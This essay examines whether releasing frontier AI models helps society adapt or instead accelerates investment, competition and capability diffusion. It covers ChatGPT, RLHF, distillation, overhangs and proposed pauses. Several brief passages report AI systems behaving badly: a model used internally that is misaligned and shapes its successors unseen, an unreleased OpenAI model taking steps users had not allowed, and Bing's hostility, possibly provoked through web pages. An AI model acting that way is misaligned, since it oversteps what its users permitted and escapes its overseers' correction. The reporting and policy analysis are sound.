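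The Hugging Face break-in shows a different weakness in the buffer, because the company had no warning about the unreleased models and no early access to them. Toner's buffer starts when a capability first appears, but outsiders can start preparing only when they hear about it. A developer could tell defenders about a dangerous capability as soon as its tests revealed it, without releasing anything.

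Selective access supports only part of OpenAI's case. Defenders benefit from it because attackers do not yet have the same ability, so giving everyone access sooner would reduce that benefit. A safeguard that let OpenAI release Astra's hacking abilities to everyone sooner would give defenders less time to adapt, unless it also stopped attackers from using them.

### Does use bring understanding?

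Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, and AI has become a major political issue. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

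These figures show strong awareness but not what people were aware of, because the poll combined AI with data centres, which neighbours associate with noise, water use and electricity bills. Someone may vote against a data centre without having a view on whether a model can find unknown flaws in a browser. The two concerns can go together, though. William Lawrence of Michigan, a newly elected member of the House, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

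People do learn from using a chatbot that it can draft a letter, and many learn that it invents facts. But they may learn this late, after it has harmed other people. Gstrein and colleagues mention lawyers in the United States and South Africa who submitted court documents citing cases a chatbot had made up. In the 2025 test of GPT-4o, users liked the flattering version, so using it did not lead them to notice its main fault.

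Three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said there was an "immense" gap between what AI could do and how most people used it. Most users ask everyday questions, which a much weaker model could answer almost as well. They have little reason to discover what the latest model can do in a laboratory or on a computer network, but this part of the adaptation argument depends on them doing so.

The better a safeguard hides a dangerous capability, the less society learns from a release about the danger it most needs to prepare for. Astra, for example, rightly refuses advanced hacking requests from ordinary users, so ordinary use cannot show how good it is at hacking. The public learns about that ability from OpenAI's test results and news of break-ins, both of which could exist without a public release. Society can still learn from a release about harms that safeguards do not block, such as emotional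 reliance or lost work.

### Rules that follow incidents

Some of this evidence suggests that governments respond to visible harm more than to new capabilities. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent became law in July 2026 and applied from 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). That is a little over four months, compared with more than two years between the adoption of the AI Act and the enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models. Part of the difference is that a narrow ban on something almost everyone condemns is much easier to write. The Parliament's 2023 draft is an exception to the pattern, because it followed a popular release and no comparable disaster.

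If incidents prompt most of the adaptation, gradual release might help by causing small ones early. But the people harmed have not agreed to serve as a warning, and the warning must still reach someone who can act on it, whether or not the model was public. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

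## How much does release speed up investment, competition and the spread of capabilities?

Releasing a model lets governments and the public respond to it, but may also leave them less time before more dangerous systems arrive. A successful product attracts investors, prompts rivals to compete and gives other developers something to copy, and each of these can speed up the development of those systems. In the earlier calculation, *a*, the months of acceleration per month of earlier release, covered all three effects. We can't observe how AI would have developed since 2022 without ChatGPT, so every estimate of *a* depends on a guess.

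### Christiano's defence of RLHF

The most detailed early argument about the size of this effect concerned RLHF. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, Paul Christiano published a defence of the RLHF research he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some people who worried about AI risk thought the research had done more harm than good, because it made chatbots worth selling.

Christiano had long thought that alignment would probably have to rely on people's judgments of a model's actions, as RLHF does. He expected problems when people could not judge an action's consequences, or when a model behaved well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to had little interest in these problems because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted to get the basic method working so that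 people could study how it failed.

He gave several answers to the charge that RLHF accelerated AI. He thought it mattered little to revenue then, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed it once it became valuable. He also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so the progress they cause by accident should be a small part of the total. He said withholding RLHF would lead to a more abrupt jump later. In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

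One commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT, because he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano instead credited the chat format, the easy access, and the public's ignorance of how far language models had come since GPT-3. As a rough comparison, he had seen modest differences between two similar OpenAI models, one trained on answers that reviewers had rated highly and a successor trained with RLHF.

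The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some of its first users in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that the alternatives to RLHF did not produce a product a company could sell. Others blamed careless training, or the chatbot's ability to read web pages that users had written to provoke it. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the model, so the example is weak evidence. But one commenter suggested that RLHF might improve a model's good answers only slightly while preventing many bad ones. Companies care a great deal about bad answers when deciding whether to release a chatbot, so a technique can enable a release even if it looks unimportant on average scores.

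### What was ChatGPT worth?

The critic valued ChatGPT's launch at about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano thought this was far too high and asked how it could fit alongside everything else that moved investment, such as GPT-3, better chips and decisions at Google. The critic then set out his steps:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally.
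2. Investment varies by about half of its value from year to year.
3. About half of that variation depends on which products succeed, which leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
4. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion.

He would not have been shocked by a share of 40%, or $20 billion to $50 billion. When a bank estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its effect by 50%.

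Once Christiano realised how broadly the critic was counting, he was probably happy to accept $10 billion, because it was only 2–5% of the total. He also corrected his own objection, noting that many separate causes can each move investment by $10 billion in either direction without adding up to an absurd total, because some cancel out.

They still disagreed about the effect of the extra investment. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He did not show a calculation. As a rough check, if spending doubles every year and stays 2–5% higher than it would have been, the field gets ahead by between one and a half and four weeks. Faster underlying growth or diminishing returns would reduce that to his figure. The one to four weeks used in the earlier calculation was his estimate for the whole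 effect of the release.

The critic used a multiplier of three to five because he believed ChatGPT's money would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and he estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

The difference between the two estimates depends on how long people would have taken, without ChatGPT, to notice what language models could do. Christiano expected them to have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only brought that moment forward, and everything afterwards moved with it, AGI would arrive at most 15 weeks sooner. The critic's estimate therefore implies that at least half of those 15 weeks, and perhaps all of them, carried through to AGI. Measured over 15 weeks instead of the six months assumed earlier, *a* is between about 0.07 and 0.27 on Christiano's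 estimate and between 0.53 and 1.07 on the critic's. The earlier break-even value of 0.42 falls between the two ranges.

In a separate online discussion later in 2023, two other people argued about how much such a gap affects when transformative AI arrives. One said that research continues while a product waits, and that the leading laboratories already had enough money to go at nearly full speed for a few months, so releasing a product three months earlier brings transformative AI forward by much less than three months. The other replied that new money, staff and chip orders take time to have an effect, and that AI itself speeds up later research, so an early start compounds. The first view seems more plausible for a gap as short as 15 weeks, since new recruits could hardly have changed much research by March 2023. It is less convincing over several years.

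Although Christiano's estimate was low, he had written before GPT-4 came out that OpenAI should not be deploying improved systems if it were focused on making the long-term future good. He also guessed that a whole year of acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point, whereas the earlier calculation assumed about 2.4 points. If his guess replaces that assumption and the other invented numbers stay the same, the break-even value of *a* rises from 0.42 to at least 1, so nearly all of the critic's range falls below it too. Someone can therefore agree with the critic about ChatGPT's effect and still think the lost time mattered fairly little, or agree with Christiano about the effect and still oppose the release.

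### Spending before and after ChatGPT

Some of the spending data, which now run to late 2026, show a sharp break after November 2022, as one would expect if ChatGPT had a large effect.

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the total computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Part of the 2023 surge came from Nvidia's new H100 chip, which would have sold well without those launches. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that the largest cloud companies' spending and the capacity they add each quarter had both "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch.

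Total capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is a less clear case. The data-graphics site Voronoi puts it at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, growth of about 32% a year. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for 2025 and about $650 billion planned for 2026. The last column of the table shows what the four companies would have spent if the 2015 to 2020 growth rate had continued.

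| Year | Actual or planned spending, $ billion | Spending at the 2015–2020 growth rate, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | 94 |
| 2024 | 224 | 283 |
| 2025 | 359 | 373 |
| 2026 | about 650 (planned) | 491 |

On this comparison, spending did not pass the old trend until 2026. ChatGPT may still have had an effect, because companies rarely keep increasing their spending by a third every year, and without AI the growth would probably have slowed. The totals also include warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and the two sources may count spending slightly differently. Growth looks steeper when measured from the release of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle has grown 70% a year since then. The trend held at the start of 2026, when the five companies spent $156.1 billion in a quarter,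 close to the $155.1 billion Epoch had projected, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Corporate investment in AI, which includes mergers and share sales as well as funding for start-ups, did not rise steadily either. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's digest of Stanford University's annual figures, gives $360 billion for 2021, $253 billion for 2024 and $581.7 billion for 2025. Investment in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, was thus still lower than in the year before the launch. Our World in Data warns that interest rates and investors' general mood also affect these figures, and both changed sharply between 2021 and 2024. The shift towards generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is clearer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that funding for it more than tripled in 2025 and made up nearly half of all private funding for AI.

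The trend that matters most for dangerous systems is growth in the computing power developers use to train their largest models. Epoch AI estimates that for language models it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (likely range four to six), and this single rate covers the years both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Similarly, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months.

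This counts against a large, sudden acceleration at the frontier. However, each fivefold increase costs much more than the one before. OpenAI could hardly have paid for its recent training runs out of what GPT-3 earned, so ChatGPT's revenue may have kept growth steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Later data also cast doubt on the critic's multiplier of three to five. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading laboratories. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, so the multiplier may become more realistic with time.

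Frontier training did not visibly speed up in the first year or so after ChatGPT, which fits Christiano's estimate better than the critic's. The data for later years are inconclusive. If the money that followed ChatGPT prevented a slowdown in 2025 or 2026, the total speedup could be many months.

### How Google, Microsoft and others reacted

A popular product can also lead rivals to release technology they already have. Google had a conversational model called LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared, but had not released it as a product for the general public. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In February 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, built on LaMDA, one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in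 a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories. Microsoft announced a further investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January, Meta set up a generative AI product group in February, and the Chinese company Baidu presented its own chatbot in March.

These reactions are the strongest evidence that the release had an effect, because they came within five months and several of the companies openly linked them to ChatGPT. The main effect was that products came out sooner. Google already knew how to build a chatbot, but ChatGPT gave it a reason to accept the embarrassment of releasing an unreliable one. The merger of Google's laboratories probably did affect research, because it concentrated people and computing power on fewer, larger models. Christiano's critic worried most about this kind of change. He thought regulation would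 be harder to pass with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI, and that neither company was as careful as the laboratories that had previously led the field.

The race might have started within months anyway. Start-ups building on language models were already raising money at valuations of a billion dollars or more, image generators had caught the public's attention in 2022, and GPT-4 was on its way.

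Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it was trying to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed.

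If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, Google's alarm might have come up to half a year earlier. Holding Claude back probably gained some time, but only until another company released a chatbot. It also didn't remove the pressure on others. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared that rivals would release chatbots first, and partly to collect feedback that would help them improve GPT-4. It is therefore hard to attribute the launch to iterative deployment alone.

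One participant in the 2023 discussion of product timing guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. His opponent thought that estimate was far too high. If even part of the guess is right, a company can speed up a race by being known to have a good model, whether or not it sells the model.

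### "Others would do it soon anyway"

Much of Christiano's defence depends on the claim that someone else would soon have done the same work. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, replied with three objections in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023).

It argued that researchers overlook valuable ideas more often than Christiano assumed. Before ChatGPT, few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one researcher may not have been obvious to others. One example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to work through a problem in steps. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began to train models to do it, and the models improved significantly.

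The players could discover the technique only because they had access to a model, and a developer that gives millions of people access will find more such techniques sooner. OpenAI says the main safety benefit of release is learning from users, but this learning also speeds up capabilities.

Conjecture's second objection was that a small step forward now has a large effect later, because progress is exponential in its early stages. This is only partly right. Suppose capability grows fivefold a year and a discovery raises it by 5% today. The absolute gain grows over time, but capability reaches any given level just 11 days earlier, whether that level is one year away or ten. The discovery brings later capabilities forward by more than that only if it also speeds up later growth, for example by attracting researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else, or by producing AI that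 speeds up AI research.

The last objection was that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses them in the same way. Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, though not among the top ten, and that he had sped it up by a few days. If 100 people had each sped it up by three days, the total would be about ten months, and Conjecture is right that each of them could honestly call their own effect negligible. However, the group would have sped up AI by that total only if nobody else would have done the same work in their place.

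Conjecture concluded that anyone who speeds up AI for the sake of safety should need an overwhelming case, because money and prestige already reward people for finding arguments to do so. That is a reasonable warning about OpenAI, which earns revenue from the releases it defends, but it doesn't settle whether a particular argument is wrong. Requiring overwhelming evidence would also rule out almost any decision, including a decision to wait, because nobody can measure the main quantities in this field.

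### How capabilities spread

Capability diffusion, the spread of an ability beyond the developer that first had it, happens in several ways, some of which depend more on public release than others.

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The stronger model's developer has already done the difficult part, getting a model to answer well, so the copy needs far less computing power and human feedback. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to train a small model from Meta on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. In simple conversations, the result followed instructions much like OpenAI's model. It was still much weaker, because it had learned mainly the form of the answers and not all of the ability behind them.

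Developers have accused competitors of doing this on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress that month. Both companies compete with the developers they accused and favour limits on China's access to advanced chips, so they have reasons to stress the problem. Even if the accusations are true, they don't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying, because these developers also do strong research themselves.

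Distillation depends heavily on access, since a copier needs the original model's answers. A misuse classifier that blocks answers about attacking computer networks also keeps them out of the copier's training data. This protection is incomplete because a model that learns to program well from harmless answers will also become better at hacking.

ChatGPT showed how many people would use a chatbot, and competitors could act on that without using any of the model's answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that a model could improve greatly by working through problems at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, but about four months later DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, and published its method. A detailed announcement with test results might have given competitors most of the same encouragement, even if OpenAI had never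 released o1.

Finally, a developer can publish a model's weights. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the evaluator and the capability measured. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the gap has been about four months on its general index of capabilities, slightly wider than in October 2025. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short cybersecurity tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. Its lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 for overall ability and with Opus 4.6 for cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Data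 Insights* reported a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months for the next model in the series, GLM-5.3.

| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
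| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, given that the testers used different tasks. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking, because AISI found a narrower gap in cybersecurity and Epoch found a slightly wider one in general ability. The lags are short compared with the 44 months between ChatGPT's launch and EU enforcement. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. So far the spread of capabilities has not produced a visible wave of attacks on ordinary people. Polls that Epoch commissioned in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though they would miss a small number of very damaging attacks on companies or governments.

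### How much of this needs a public release?

A short lag doesn't prove that open-weight developers catch up because closed models are released. They also gain from published research, better chips and their own experiments, which would continue if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped releasing models. If they rely mostly on distillation, holding a model back for three months should delay the open-weight equivalent by about three months. If they rely mostly on their own research, holding it back would barely delay the open-weight equivalent, and the public would get that model while the closed one was still unreleased.

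OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities offer a partial test of whether release speeds the spread of capabilities. If open-weight models keep trailing by six or seven months, one with those abilities should appear around March or April 2027. If one does appear by then, copiers did not need access to the answers. A much longer delay would suggest that selective access slows the spread, and that safeguards that keep dangerous answers from the public do more than directly prevent misuse. One case could not settle the question, because someone might steal the weights or a Chinese developer might make unusually fast progress.

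A developer can also use its models to speed up its own work without releasing them. Epoch reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If AI comes to do much of the work of building its successors, a model's effect on the pace of progress will depend more on how its developer uses it internally than on who can buy it. Revenue from customers would still matter because it helps pay for computing power.

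### Money and people for safety

Defenders of release reply that the attention ChatGPT attracted also brought money and staff to safety. The British government announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI in April 2023, and the task force became AISI. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety research and policy in 2022, and about 1,100 in 2025. That is growth of about 40% a year, which is fast for a research field, but corporate investment in AI grew by about 130% in 2025 alone.

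The gap in spending is also large. If each of the 1,100 people cost $1 million a year, a generous estimate, the total would be $1.1 billion, or about 0.2% of the $581.7 billion that companies invested in AI in 2025. The share at leading developers is probably higher, because the count misses many engineers who build monitoring systems for products, and much corporate investment is unrelated to advanced models. In a discussion with Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected between 1% and 5%, and doubted that money and time would easily produce useful research.

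It is also unclear how much of the growth in safety work was caused by release. Christiano thought the field had been growing independently of the wider interest in AI, and that one downside of acceleration is that it leaves the field less time to grow before it is needed. Government institutes are easier to trace to ChatGPT, since ministers paid little attention to safety work before 2023. A small research group that would have doubled in size by 2025 anyway lost more than it gained from the attention if dangerous systems now arrive several months sooner.

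## Would holding models back lead to a larger and riskier jump later?

Someone may accept that release speeds up the field and still think holding models back is worse. If developers withhold models, or stop building them, abilities that would have reached the public gradually may arrive all at once, before anyone has had practice with something weaker. People in the field call this stored-up progress an overhang. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI wrote that many people there thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then take a long time to become far more powerful, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Hadshar and Lintz (2023) quote this passage and try to reconstruct it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*.

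### Idle chips and unreleased models

A compute overhang builds up when developers stop training larger models while manufacturers keep making more and better chips. After a five-year pause, for example, the first developer to resume could buy all at once the computing power that the field would otherwise have added in stages, and its model might be far ahead of anything people had seen.

Alexander describes a version of this argument that also applies to research methods. If researchers do little work now, they will miss ways to get the same performance with less computing power. An AI somewhat smarter than people could later find these methods and use them to become much smarter without anyone noticing. If researchers have already found them, the AI will need more computing power to improve, and a billion dollars' worth of new machines is slow to assemble and hard to hide.

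The possibility of a larger jump later is an argument for developing AI earlier, so that developers use chips and methods as they appear, but it isn't a reason to release models, since developers can use the chips just as well for models they keep inside the company.

Capability can also build up inside developers. If they keep training at full speed but hold models back, a gap opens between the best model a developer has and the best one outsiders have tried. This gap is a reason to release finished models sooner, but not to train the next one sooner. Someone could accept this argument and still want OpenAI to train at half the speed and release everything. Release-enabling safeguards directly affect only this kind of overhang, because they let developers release finished models but do not change how many chips the world has, except through the investment that a popular release attracts.

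Some abilities are hidden even from the developer until someone finds the right way to ask for them. This was part of Christiano's worry about an abrupt jump, since he expected people to underestimate AI systems for longer without RLHF. Conjecture replied that nobody can draw a clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability, and that we have no theory of which abilities are safe in which model, so something harmless in GPT-3 may not be harmless in GPT-4. This is a strong objection to hunting for hidden abilities as a safety measure. It is a weaker objection to releasing a model that the developer has already tested thoroughly, because the discovery has already happened and the release mainly changes who knows about it.

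### How large the steps have been

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of tests into one number per model, gives a rough idea of how large the steps between public models have been. The index rose about 41 points between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126, and September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored about 167. Between GPT-4 and June 2026, 17 models set a new record, so the average step was about 2 points. The largest steps, of 6.6 and 6.0 points, came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, which were among the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The largest public steps therefore came with a new training method rather than after a long wait. Epoch's margin of error for one model is often 5 points or more, so the size of any single step is uncertain, but the total rise is much less so.

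If developers had released GPT-4 and then nothing until Astra, people would have faced a jump in capability about six times as large as any they actually faced. Epoch AI records that GPT-4 got 92% on a set of grade-school maths problems but 1% on a test modelled on a hard American high-school competition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians. Nobody outside the laboratories would have dealt with the models in between, so hospitals, schools and browser makers would have met Astra with habits formed on GPT-4.

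Epoch's formula shows why the size of a step matters so much. It estimates a model's score on a test as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's place on the index, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. GPT-5, about 24 points above GPT-4, got 87% on the competition test. A curve through the two scores has an α of about 0.27. On that curve, a 6-point step from GPT-4 raises the score from 1% to about 5%, while a 41-point step raises it to nearly 100%. Actual scores scatter widely around such a curve, but the contrast would survive a good deal of scatter. After a small step, people see a model that occasionally succeeds at something new and have a while to think about it.

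However, the index does not measure danger. Its tests mostly cover things like mathematics and programming, and its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, reports that the record before Astra was 163, which makes Astra's gain about 4 points. That is smaller than o1-mini's gain, yet OpenAI described Astra as a "significant jump in cyber capabilities" and rated it Critical. A modest gain on a general index can therefore accompany a very large gain in a dangerous ability. The index also does not measure how models behave, and GPT-6.1 Astra was kept from release because of its behavior.

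Small steps can also come too fast. Epoch AI found that the index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, and since that September the record has risen by about 14 points a year. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a new record came every seven or eight weeks. A developer can halve the size of its steps by releasing twice as often, but this gives a regulator no extra time. Alexander's alternative, releasing a model and then waiting, would slow the pace.

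The comparison may already need updating. Globaia, an educational site that charts AI trends, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a score of 174 and calls the change a jump. But Globaia uses a recalculated index, on which GPT-4 scores 122, so subtracting Astra's 167 from 174 would not correctly measure the increase.

### Time now or time later

Hadshar and Lintz did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the case they set out. They concede that a gradual transition would be safer after a long wait than after a short one. Their argument for hurrying is that the transition is more likely to be gradual if it starts soon. Their two main reasons are that computing power was scarcer than it might later be, and that in 2023 only a handful of laboratories, all Western and mostly worried about AI risk, would have had to agree to slow down.

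The second reason has not held up well. By July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had a model, Kimi K3, that Epoch scored at 157, about 5 points below the record. Using up time while agreement is easy works only if the developers do agree, and for three years they mostly raced each other.

Hurrying also gives up time now for time later. One reader of the essay estimated the trade-off by assuming that better methods contribute about as much to progress as better hardware. A six-month pause in research would then gain six months at today's level of AI but lose about three months later, because hardware keeps improving during the pause and developers catch up quickly afterwards. By this estimate, a pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than two present ones. Another reader thought that time close to powerful AI was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case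 the pause would not be worthwhile.

Another commenter objected that companies cannot choose a gradual transition, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. He still saw a case for hurrying, which he illustrated with invented odds. If the technology allows a sudden leap and alignment is hard, hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises it from 5% to 50%. With those odds, one would have to be about 98% sure of the first case to prefer going slowly. But that threshold is so high mainly because he assumed a gain of 45 points, and Alexander's doubts about racing now in order to slow down later are reasons to expect a much smaller gain.

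OpenAI's own pursuit of computing power also undercuts the compute argument. In February 2024, after reports that Altman wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production, critics pointed out that someone worried about too many chips should not be trying to make more, since new factories would ease the shortage that was supposed to keep the transition gradual. Speeding up AI does not in itself make the transition gradual; the effect depends on which part of progress speeds up. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then resumed work, AGI would come 20 years later and the transition would be just as abrupt.

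Defenders answered that new chips would go straight into use rather than sit idle, and that developers would find faults as they scaled up. This is a fair point about idle chips, but a developer can switch machines from serving customers to training or running a stronger system as soon as someone finds a better method. The critics are therefore mostly right, and OpenAI cannot easily cite the compute overhang to justify its speed. Their criticism does not affect the case for releasing models that already exist.

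### Release, withhold or slow down

To compare the choices roughly, assume that the index rises 14 points a year, that hardware and methods each supply half of the rise, and that all the leading developers follow the same policy.

| Policy for one year | What the public meets | What builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and release | 14 points, in steps of about 2 | A short lead inside each developer |
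| Develop and withhold | Nothing, then 14 points at once | 14 points of capability that only insiders can use |
| Develop at half speed | 7 points, in smaller or rarer steps | Unused chips worth about 3.5 points |
| Stop, then resume | Nothing, then up to 7 points at once | Unused chips worth about 7 points |

On these assumptions, withholding produces the largest jump only if all developers withhold. If just one does, a rival soon releases something similar, as happened after Anthropic held back its first Claude, and the best public model is slightly less capable than it would have been.

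*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes two dangers of using AI out of public view. One is that a developer uses a misaligned model for AI research, and the model influences its successors before anyone detects the misalignment. The other is that a few people gain great power without outsiders knowing. A company that can run thousands of capable agents needs fewer employees, so there are fewer people who might object or tell the public.

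In 2025 much of this was speculative, but by late 2026 AI companies were using agents internally on a large scale. Globaia reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One of the company's monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these reached a human reviewer. Fortune reported in September that agents at OpenAI had taken over much of the troubleshooting that internal teams used to do for researchers. People still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed some human help.

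METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The public therefore has to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Even so, outsiders learned about unreleased models, which weakens the claim that only release can end secrecy.

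These dangers also remain when a developer releases its models, because its staff use each one first. In July 2026, while OpenAI was selling other models, its employees saw an unreleased one take steps that users had not allowed. Prompt release shortens the period in which a company has a model nobody else knows about. This helps somewhat when releases come every couple of months, but a period of internal use still precedes each one.

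Instead of withholding a model entirely, a developer can release it with some abilities restricted. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to offer the model to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. This is the result that supporters of release-enabling safeguards hope for, because the public can see roughly how capable the frontier is. However, an overhang remains in the two restricted fields. If someone steals the weights or finds a way round the safeguards, ordinary users and attackers will gain those abilities all at once.

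Developing more slowly is the only one of the three policies that gives people more time before any given level of capability exists. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. If developers had agreed that March to a limit of 7 points a year on the index, an Astra-level model would have arrived around the start of 2029. A real agreement would need a better measure than the index, since developers could hold down their scores on the chosen tests. It would also have to cover unreleased models, or developers could comply by withholding more capable models instead of developing them more slowly.

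The call to slow down became more urgent in November 2026. Using METR's estimate, all six forecasters in an AI Futures Project update expected an AI able to match the best human AI researchers to exist at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They described their analysis as highly preliminary, but called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Other researchers noted that a one-off speedup would fit METR's data equally well, and that if the real speedup was much smaller, superintelligence might come around 2030 instead.

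If the forecast is even roughly right, the 2023 argument for haste now supports slowing down. The argument was that spending less time on weak systems would leave more time with strong ones, and strong ones have started to arrive. Altman's promise that OpenAI would be "paced by" its safety work is consistent with this, though one company cannot give the world much extra time while its rivals continue.

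An overhang would still build up during a pause, but it would be modest if the pause were short. On the assumptions above, chips that arrived during a one-year pause would add about 7 points when training resumed, roughly the size of the step to o1-mini. The jump could approach 14 points if researchers kept improving their methods during the pause. METR measured recent progress at Anthropic at about 29 points a year, and at that rate both figures would double. Governments could also shrink the backlog by slowing chip production, which may be easier to enforce than limits on software because advanced chips depend on a few suppliers in a few countries. The overhang objection is much stronger against a ten-year cap on training that leaves chip production alone, since by the end a small group could afford a run far above the limit.

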